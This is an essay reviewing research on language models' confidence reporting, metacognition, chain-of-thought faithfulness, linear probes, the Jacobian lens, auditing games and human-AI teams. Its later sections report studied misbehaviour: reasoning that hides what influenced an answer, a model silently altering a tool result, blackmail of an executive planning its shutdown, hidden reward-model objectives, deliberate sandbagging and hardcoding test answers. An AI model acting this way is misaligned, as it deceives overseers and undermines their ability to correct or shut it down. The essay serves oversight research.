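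Models trained to reason before answering did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, close to the true 54.2%, while chat models averaged 66.5% against a true 52.8%. But LifeEval suits reasoning, because a model can work out its chances of being right from what it knows about life expectancy, and it may have seen the life tables in training. The advantage is less clear on other tasks. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites one study in which reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models, and another, limited to manipulating digits, in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse.

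The researchers also excluded 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score them. Those responses may have been among the most useful to a supervisor. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures probably do not apply to current ones.

### Its own limits, or difficulty in general?

A model can give useful confidence figures without knowing anything about itself. If it has learned that language models in general find questions about obscure statutes hard, it can be less confident about those questions and usually be right to do so. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models also know about their own abilities. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, and it is "individuated" if a model can judge, before attempting a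 question, whether it in particular can answer it.

One study asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then compared the models in pairs. Suppose two assistants are equally accurate overall but fail on different contracts. If each knows its own limits, the one that says it can handle a contract should usually do better on it than the one that says it cannot. Kendall's tau measures how consistently the more confident model does better. It is 1 if that model always does better and 0 if confidence makes no difference.

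The average values of tau were close to zero, at 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad maths and 0.072 for another set of maths problems. Even these may have little to do with self-knowledge. A model that answers no to everything and then refuses to attempt the questions is both less confident and less accurate than other models, which raises tau. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation between confidence and accuracy disappeared on every benchmark except the second maths set. On that set, reasoning models were solving the problem when asked whether they could, and the relation came mainly from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model.

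Moran and Whiting exclude this kind of success because they are looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on trying the task. The analyst has no reason to exclude it, and is better off if the assistant opens the amendments to find out how sure it should be.

A model's general sense of what is difficult would also be enough to help her decide which contracts to check, if it were accurate. But on general-knowledge questions, the correlation between how difficult models expected questions to be and how difficult they actually found them was 0.59 overall, and only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed with one another. The models mostly recognised questions that nearly all of them could answer or that nearly none could.

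Moran and Whiting also asked one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) the same yes-or-no question 20 times. They compared the model's share of yes answers with the average judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as hedging words and length. The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUC.

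| Benchmark and model | Own repeated judgement | All models' judgement | Question wording alone | Question and reasoning wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| Maths: GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Mixed subjects: GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Scientific code: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad maths: Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
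| General knowledge: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge: GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

Other models' judgements usually predicted a model's success better than its own did. On law questions, Gemini Flash's judgement of whether it would be right was no better than chance, although the wording of its reasoning contained a good deal of information about this. Some of that information came from the question, which alone gave an AUC of 0.662.

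The study has limits. A yes or no conveys less than a percentage, and some questions may have become unanswerable when the researchers removed the accompanying text. The results also cover only what models report about themselves, so they do not rule out better self-knowledge that a model fails to report.

### Training models to report their confidence

If a model carries information that its stated confidence leaves out, training might teach it to use that information. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of training. The two correlations are not quite comparable, because the trained models gave their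 estimates through an added component instead of in words.

The researchers then looked at what the models had learned to predict. They compared the estimates with accuracy, measured as the probability the model gave to the right option, and with consistency, which is high whenever the model strongly favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is greatest when the probabilities are all equal. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88.

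On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the estimates followed accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. On medical questions about new topics, they followed consistency more closely (0.94) than accuracy (0.81), and were far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The estimates of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model can learn where it goes wrong on familiar kinds of questions, but that on other questions its estimates mainly reflect how consistent its answers are.

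Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a confidence figure with each answer. For every training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one came up. They then used the accuracy of answers with that level of agreement as the target figure. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results after training on the first three sets of questions together.

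| Test questions | In training? | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School maths | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

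The test questions were new even in the subjects used for training. Gains in those subjects were large, but the untrained model had a lot of room to improve. Its calibration error of 0.75 on school maths means it was so overconfident that it can have got at most about a quarter of the answers right. Gains in new subjects were much smaller, and calibration got worse on common misconceptions, where a model may well give the same popular wrong answer every time. In law, the trained model's AUC of 0.63 would still leave the analyst with little idea of which drafts to check.

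The training did not transfer to a closely related task either. Steyvers and colleagues asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Models trained only to give a figure for one answer did not reliably improve at this comparison, nor did training on comparisons reliably improve the figures. An assistant that gives sensible percentages may therefore be no good at telling the analyst which of two contracts to check first. Training on both tasks raised the AUC in law slightly further, to 0.66, but it left Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

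Another approach trains a model to state confidence that matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates internal confidence from how much the model's repeated answers agree. The training rewards the model for stating confidence that matches this estimate, and gives extra weight to good responses when the model accurately predicts how close the match will be.

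The models were trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia set and tested on ten sets, including maths and science. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, without losing accuracy. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which lacks the extra weighting, they scored 0.77 and 0.51 respectively.

This transferred better than the training by Steyvers and colleagues, but it also had an easier target. Together, the three studies suggest that models can learn to report how settled an answer is and that this skill transfers fairly well to new subjects, while the ability to tell which settled answers are wrong transfers much less. If the purchasing assistant always ignores amendments, it could honestly report high confidence in every wrong draft. Training on examples that include amendments might correct this, but only for contracts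 similar to those examples.

### Do language models have metacognition at all?

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue on conceptual grounds that an AI system cannot say what it knows. A language model repeatedly chooses a next token from probabilities learned from text, and nothing in this procedure refers to truth. The same process produces true and false sentences, and a larger model predicts text better but still has no way to check it against the world. They argue that people monitor their own errors, while a model has only forced confidence and hallucination.

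Steyvers and colleagues hold the opposing view, that models have internal signals of uncertainty but express them badly. Kadavath's early results support this. In their survey, Liu and colleagues take a position between the two views. They conclude that models show some working metacognition, usually weak to moderate, and that results vary with the task and with how researchers measure confidence.

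The evidence does not fit the strongest version of the first view, that nothing inside a model distinguishes its likely errors from its right answers. In the 2024 study of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, the models' probabilities separated the two moderately well, which would have been impossible if nothing inside the models differed between them. Training also made GPT-4.1-mini better at distinguishing its right answers from its errors without making its answers more accurate, so the improvement did not come from knowing more facts. The survey also cites game-like experiments, modelled on research with animals, in which some models used their own confidence without having to report it.

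Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that none of these signals checks an answer against reality. The evidence on that point is more favourable to them. Yax and colleagues found that confidence on unfamiliar topics followed consistency, and they suggest that a model may be unable to detect its settled errors from the inside. Moran and Whiting found no sign that models could report their individual limits without attempting the task.

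The second view therefore seems closer to the truth, but it can be overstated. Better expression of uncertainty would tell a supervisor when a model is wavering between answers. It would not reveal an error that the model makes every time, and part of the signal may only be a general sense of which questions look hard. For the analyst, whether the word "metacognition" applies matters less than whether her assistant's figures separate right drafts from wrong ones on her own contracts. She can find out by recording the figures for the random sample of drafts she checks.

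### Written reasoning as a report

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor might read it to see what the answer is based on. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it mentions whatever influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's reasoning acknowledges the information it used. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer. In those cases, Claude's reasoning acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's 39%. Further training that rewarded right answers made Claude's reasoning acknowledge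 hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the analyst should not take length as a sign of openness. However, the hints were artificial, and a model can follow one without working anything out. Reasoning may reveal more when the model can't solve the problem without writing out intermediate steps. The survey by Liu and colleagues also cites a more favourable result, in which GPT-5 described how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people could. GPT-4o could not do this.

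A retrieved note can act as a hint in the analyst's work. Suppose the software inserts the note that English law governed last week's contract, and the assistant's reasoning for today's draft cites only clause 14 of the main agreement. A mention of the note would have been useful to the analyst, but she cannot conclude from its absence that the note had no influence on the draft. Comparing drafts written with and without the note remains the better test, and is much like what Chen and colleagues did.

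Newer models may not be easier to supervise by reading their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that changes in training could make a model's written reasoning less informative about what it is doing. A supervisor who has learned to catch a model's mistakes this way should therefore test whether the method still works after an update.

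## Can researchers find knowledge that a model does not state?

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, and its stated confidence can leave out uncertainty that shows up in its probabilities. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They call information hidden knowledge when they can detect it inside a model but it does not appear in the model's answers. The analyst in the purchasing department can't look inside her assistant, so hidden knowledge helps her only if someone else finds it and turns it into something she can use.

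### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one particular fact from these numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations of the analyst's assistant reveal that a governing-law line is wrong. They would proceed like this:

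1. They collect drafts that people have already checked, some with the right law and some with the wrong one. They run each draft through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token.
2. Software finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for right drafts and low for wrong ones.
3. The researchers fix the weights and apply the formula to drafts about other contracts. If it separates right drafts from wrong ones there too, the activations contain information about the difference.

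The usual formula converts the weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

*h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *p* the estimated probability that the draft is right. A real probe has thousands of weights, but in a small example with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82.

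The third step matters because a probe has so many weights that it can fit a small set of examples by accident. The new contracts must also involve different facts, or the probe may have learned the answers itself. Even then, it may detect something that only accompanies errors. For example, if most of the wrong drafts came from long files, a probe could score well by measuring length.

### Facts that never reach the answer

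Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than they state. Their measure of knowledge does not depend on any single answer. For each question, they take a set of right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and count how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

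This resembles the AUC, but it compares answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. A model with a *K* of 1 ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

The result depends on how the researchers score the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations after it had read the question and a proposed answer. They count knowledge as hidden if the internal score gives a significantly higher *K* than any external score does.

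One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored six answers. Two ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Top answer | Pairs in the right order | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
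| Same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of replying "true" | Tie: BMW Group and Volvo Buses | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but it scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080. Someone who saw only the score for "Volvo" would have mistaken a right answer for a wrong one. A probe can therefore compare answers well without reliably showing whether any one of them is right.

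The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters these questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A language model marked the answers, and the researchers added the right answer by hand where it was missing. In every combination of model and question type, the probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

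For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when it was supplied. The probe's practical use is limited because it can only rank answers, not produce them. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

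The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no such training. Training can also teach models to state their confidence more accurately, which might close some of the gap without access to their internals. But Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so it cannot have memorised them. They left out larger models because of the cost. Calderon and colleagues, who tested much larger models by prompting alone, also found many facts that the models did not state when asked directly, so the problem is probably not confined to small models.

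### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may ignore it. Suppose an amendment specifies that English law governs a contract, and a probe detects English law in the assistant's activations, but the assistant's draft names New York law. The activations evidently reflect the amendment, but something else determined which law the draft named.

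To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented a chess concept as a direction in the activations, that is, a list of numbers *v*, and blended it into the activations *z* for a given position:

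*z*′ = (1 − *α*) *z* + *αβ* (‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖) *v*

*α* and *β* control the size of the change. Strengthening a concept this way could make AlphaZero better at puzzles that required it, and the improvement was larger for directions that had identified the concept more accurately in earlier tests. This suggests that AlphaZero uses the concept when choosing a move.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much broader set of such experiments on its Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and reason with, but cannot report most of its processing. "Global workspace" is a term from neuroscience for information that many parts of the brain can use at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

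Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations affects the model's final activations, for the current token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix *J*, and use it to convert any activations *h* at that layer into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of one chosen fact, the lens needs no labelled examples and can turn up words that nobody was looking for.

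Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

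Another experiment shows that finding a word on the list doesn't tell researchers which tasks the model uses it for. A model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the researchers asked it to do. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used this representation to report on the language and reason about it, and evidently used something else to write it. The results were similar across eight passages.

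The lens can also reveal assessments that a supervisor would want to know about. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and did not tell the user. "Secret" appeared on the lens's list immediately after the wrong output. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, and the list included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of responses that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognizing that the situation was artificial had therefore helped keep the model from attempting blackmail.

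Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for monitoring but not sufficient, because it misses several things:

- It lists single tokens, so a concept that takes several words may appear in pieces or not at all.
- It does not show how concepts relate. A list containing "England", "York" and "amendment" would not tell the analyst which document chose which law.
- Routine processing can bypass the representations it reads. A model can break lines at the right width without any number appearing on the list, although numbers do appear when someone asks it for the length. A harmful habit might become just as automatic.
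- Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The lens also shows which concepts are active, but not whether they are right. If the assistant had settled on the wrong law, the list would presumably contain that wrong law. Anthropic also ran these experiments on its own models. *External commentary* explains that the company invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, but their comments cannot take the place of replication.

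### Do these tools help investigators?

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave in an undesirable way and another tries to discover what is wrong with it. Investigators with black-box access can only send prompts and read the responses, while those with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals.

Marks and colleagues set up such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with reward models, which grade responses automatically. Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that these graders had certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to satisfy those biases while hiding that it was doing so. They then had teams with black-box or white-box access try to discover the objective. Three of four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).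 This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but one game with four teams is too little evidence to establish how much any particular tool contributed, and the same teams cannot play again once they know the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even when the prompt was an ordinary question such as 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. However, they already knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. A team that did not know the objective would have had to pick these two words out of a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

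*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how hard it can be to find knowledge that a model does not state. Human investigators looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Prompting the models and analyzing their transcripts failed to expose some of them. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one of these but also raised false alarms, partly because the opposing team had trained models to have distracting habits, such as using double negatives. The investigators found the probes' results hard to interpret, validate and trust, and could not tell the correct ones from the false alarms. An analysis after the game found that probes had been much more effective than black-box methods.

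Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, but with an AI investigator instead of people. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattery or a covert preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

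The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and required no access to the target's internals. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on versions with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered the activations to make the target more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

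Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool showed the agent features connected with the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not consider that the model might be cheating in this way.

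A person might have made the connection, or might have found the output even more confusing. There is little evidence from 2026 on how these tools affect human investigators' results. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, includes a user study. The study compares how well people understand text generation after using one of two tools, including whether they can tell a confident model from a correct one. That understanding would be useful to the analyst, but it is different from finding more errors in contracts.

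### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to teach people. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that corresponded to its plans. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information absent from human games. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four grandmasters, three of whom were rated above 2700, among the strongest players in the world.

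The players first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Right before study | Right after study | Positions in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
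| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more position than before. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The two tests also used different positions, which may have differed in difficulty.

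The players' written reasoning gives some further support. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by unconventional means. One grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four positions before studying this concept and found the plan in two of four afterwards. Another concept favoured gaining space over winning back lost pieces. One player chose AlphaZero's move in a position before studying this concept but missed it in a different position afterwards. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

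The researchers examined the activations and gave the grandmasters positions and moves, which the players already knew how to study. Researchers could similarly use a model's internals to select a few contracts that show how the assistant handles amendments, and the analyst could study the contracts and drafts. This would resemble the lessons that Mozannar and colleagues built from groups of similar cases, except that researchers would use the model's internals to form the groups.

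AlphaZero plays better than any human, so a grandmaster can usually gain by imitating it, but the analyst's assistant is sometimes wrong about points she can check herself. If she learned to read contracts the way it does, she might learn to overlook amendments too. She needs to understand how the assistant works so that she can predict its mistakes, and the chess study did not test that.

### From the laboratory to a supervisor's screen

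Most of these methods require access to a model's weights or activations, which customers of commercial assistants rarely have. The supplier would have to run the tools and pass on the results, which customers would struggle to verify. A probe is also trained on the activations of one version of a model, so the supplier would need to retest it after every update and probably retrain it.

The amount of computation needed varies widely between methods. Gekhman and colleagues needed about 1.7 million sampled answers for each model to measure hidden knowledge. Running a trained probe takes little computation by comparison, as does the Jacobian lens, which needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has computed the matrix. Producing the checked examples needed to show that a tool works on a particular kind of contract may take more resources than the computation.

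False alarms are a problem even for a good probe, because most drafts are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts give the wrong law, and a probe flags 90% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong drafts and 95 right ones, so only about a third of its 140 warnings are justified. The probe could still help the analyst, who would open 140 contracts instead of 1,000 and miss five errors. But if nobody told her to expect about two false alarms for every real error, she might start ignoring the warnings. And if the probe had learned to detect long files instead of wrong answers, she would miss many more errors than five.

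Researchers can more easily use a model's internals to warn of an error than to correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods of using a model's internals to correct its errors in a safety-critical task. None could do so reliably, even though the relevant information was almost perfectly readable inside the model. Explanations of how a model works may not help with its mistakes either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits, which are simplified diagrams of the computation behind a particular behaviour. Most circuits reproduced the model's right answers but did not adequately account for its wrong ones. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one has left out whatever caused the error.

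Even an accurate explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that explanations clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other subjects. It recommends testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, identify the cause of an error or propose a fix, but notes that such studies are expensive. The analyst would have little use for a list of active features, but if she were told that the draft conflicts with the second amendment, she would know to open that amendment. A department could test the value of such messages by giving them to half of its analysts and comparing how many wrong drafts each group signed.

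## Do AI systems become part of a team's shared memory?

Besides her assistant, the analyst has a colleague in the legal team who knows about insurance clauses, a manager who remembers why one supplier got special terms, and fellow analysts with assistants of their own. Each of these people has a directory of who knows what. If they include the AI in this directory and consult it as they would a colleague, it may affect who raises doubts and how well people know each other's expertise. Researchers have looked for these effects in a hospital simulation, interviews and surveys.

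### Intensive-care teams and their ventilator

The most detailed observations come from a Swiss teaching hospital. For *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a simulated emergency: a heart attack, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI was Autovent, a ventilator that continuously adapts its breathing cycles to data such as the patient's oxygen saturation. All participants had worked with it for at least six months.

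An observer who did not know the hypotheses sorted 9,850 events in the recordings into five types. Consulting the AI included opening tabs on the ventilator's screen and looking for patterns in the data. Speaking up meant voicing a doubt or contradicting a colleague, such as rejecting a diagnosis because the ventilator's readings were far too low and the right lung did not sound clear. Two senior doctors separately scored each team's treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

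The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they did any of the five things. The lower-performing teams even consulted the ventilator slightly more, 19.1 times per 20 minutes against 16.5. Bienefeld and colleagues therefore examined what came next. If new hypotheses made up 15% of all events, one would directly follow about 15 of every 100 consultations by chance. A *z* value measures how far the actual count is from the expected count, in units of the variation that chance would produce. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as significant.

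| Sequence | Higher-performing teams (*z*) | Lower-performing teams (*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the AI, then propose a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult a colleague, then propose a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consult the AI, then speak up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consult a colleague, then speak up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-performing teams, new hypotheses and doubts followed a look at the ventilator more often than chance would predict, but neither link reached the threshold for significance in the lower-performing teams. The article prints a *p* value of 0.012 for a *z* of 1.55, which would make it significant, but the correct value is about 0.12, so this is probably a misprint.

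Bienefeld and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the groups. A rough check is possible because the difference between two independent *z* values has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The *z* values for hypotheses differ by 1.46, which could easily be chance. Those for speaking up differ by 4.22, about three standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Both calculations probably overstate the certainty, because they treat thousands of events from only 45 teams as independent.

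A median split also gives opposite labels to two teams that may be a single checklist point apart, and ignores all differences within each half. The researchers assigned people to teams at random but let each team decide how to use the ventilator, so the comparison can show at most that a pattern of behaviour accompanies better treatment, not that it improves treatment. Skilled teams may get more out of any reading. Bienefeld and colleagues coded glances at ordinary monitors separately but do not report what followed them, so the association may have little to do with AI.

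The negative values for consulting colleagues may arise because the analysis counts only the next event, rather than because people suppress each other's ideas. A question to a colleague often leads to another question, and a hypothesis that comes two steps later is not counted. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that staff find it easier to voice a doubt when it is based on a machine's data instead of their own opinion. That is plausible and would matter for oversight, but they did not test it. They also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing doubts of their own.

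Much of this may not carry over to language models. A ventilator does one job and shows measurements of the patient in front of the team, and these staff had been familiar with theirs for almost three years on average. A language model covers thousands of subjects and usually gives one person a finished conclusion in fluent prose. The analyst could use her assistant's list of amendments to question a senior lawyer's view, much as a nurse uses a reading. But a team still has to interpret a reading, and it may accept a confident summary before anyone has proposed an alternative. Bienefeld and colleagues also expect teams to behave differently with other kinds of AI.

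### A one-sided directory

Interviews provide some evidence about language models. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work such as writing, programming and research. Eleven used it daily or almost daily, and they often asked it before asking a person.

The participants had built up a fairly detailed directory of what the AI was good for, but felt that it had hardly any such directory of them. One said that it would not know to skip the background on a subject he already understood. Within a long chat it seemed to pick up something about the user, but "as soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again". It also did not approach them with questions, as a colleague who knows whom to ask would. Participants described themselves as the boss and the AI as an assistant or service provider.

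They also credited the AI with expertise while doubting what it produced, so they were happy to let it reword text they had already checked but verified facts that were new to them. They were less careful with people, and one participant accepted what her supervisor said because he was "much, much smarter". These users kept consulting the AI even though transactive memory theory suggests that people drop sources they consider unreliable. Meske and colleagues propose that a directory entry can carry a "trust marker" that prompts verification. The analyst's entry for damages caps might then read "ask the assistant, then look up the statute".

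This usefully refines the theory, but it rests on what 14 experienced users said in conversations averaging 29 minutes. Nobody watched them work, so how often they actually verify anything is unknown.

### Does its memory last only one conversation?

Meske and colleagues propose adding a new element to the theory, a "conversation-bound temporary memory". This no longer describes AI assistants in general, since Jarin and colleagues found that all five assistants they audited carried personal details from one chat to the next. Meske's participants may have used products without saved memory, or had it switched off. They may also have been mistaken, since many users believe that an assistant's memory is erased when a chat ends.

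The broader claim, that the AI lacks a directory of the people it works with, is easier to defend. To have such a directory, a system must store facts about people, retrieve the right one when it matters, and use it to decide whom to ask or what to leave out. Jarin and colleagues tested whether assistants would disclose personal details, which is a different skill.

The analyst could test this by telling the assistant that her colleague in the legal team handles insurance clauses. A week later, in a new chat, she would give it a contract with an odd insurance clause and ask for the usual summary. If the assistant suggests checking with the colleague, it has used something like a directory entry. If it mentions the colleague only when the analyst asks who knows about insurance, it has stored the fact without using it for the summary. And if the software saves notes separately for each account,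 another analyst's assistant will not have the entry, so the team would have several partial directories that nobody has compared.

### Member or external store?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI can belong to a transactive memory system. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues argued in 2024 that it can. Under their framework, as summarised by Akgun and Toker (2026) in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, people incorporate an intelligent agent into their transactive memory once it has shown sufficient mastery of a task, especially a complex one that requires a lot of knowledge. On this view, membership depends on how well the agent performs and whether people come to rely on it as they would on an expert.

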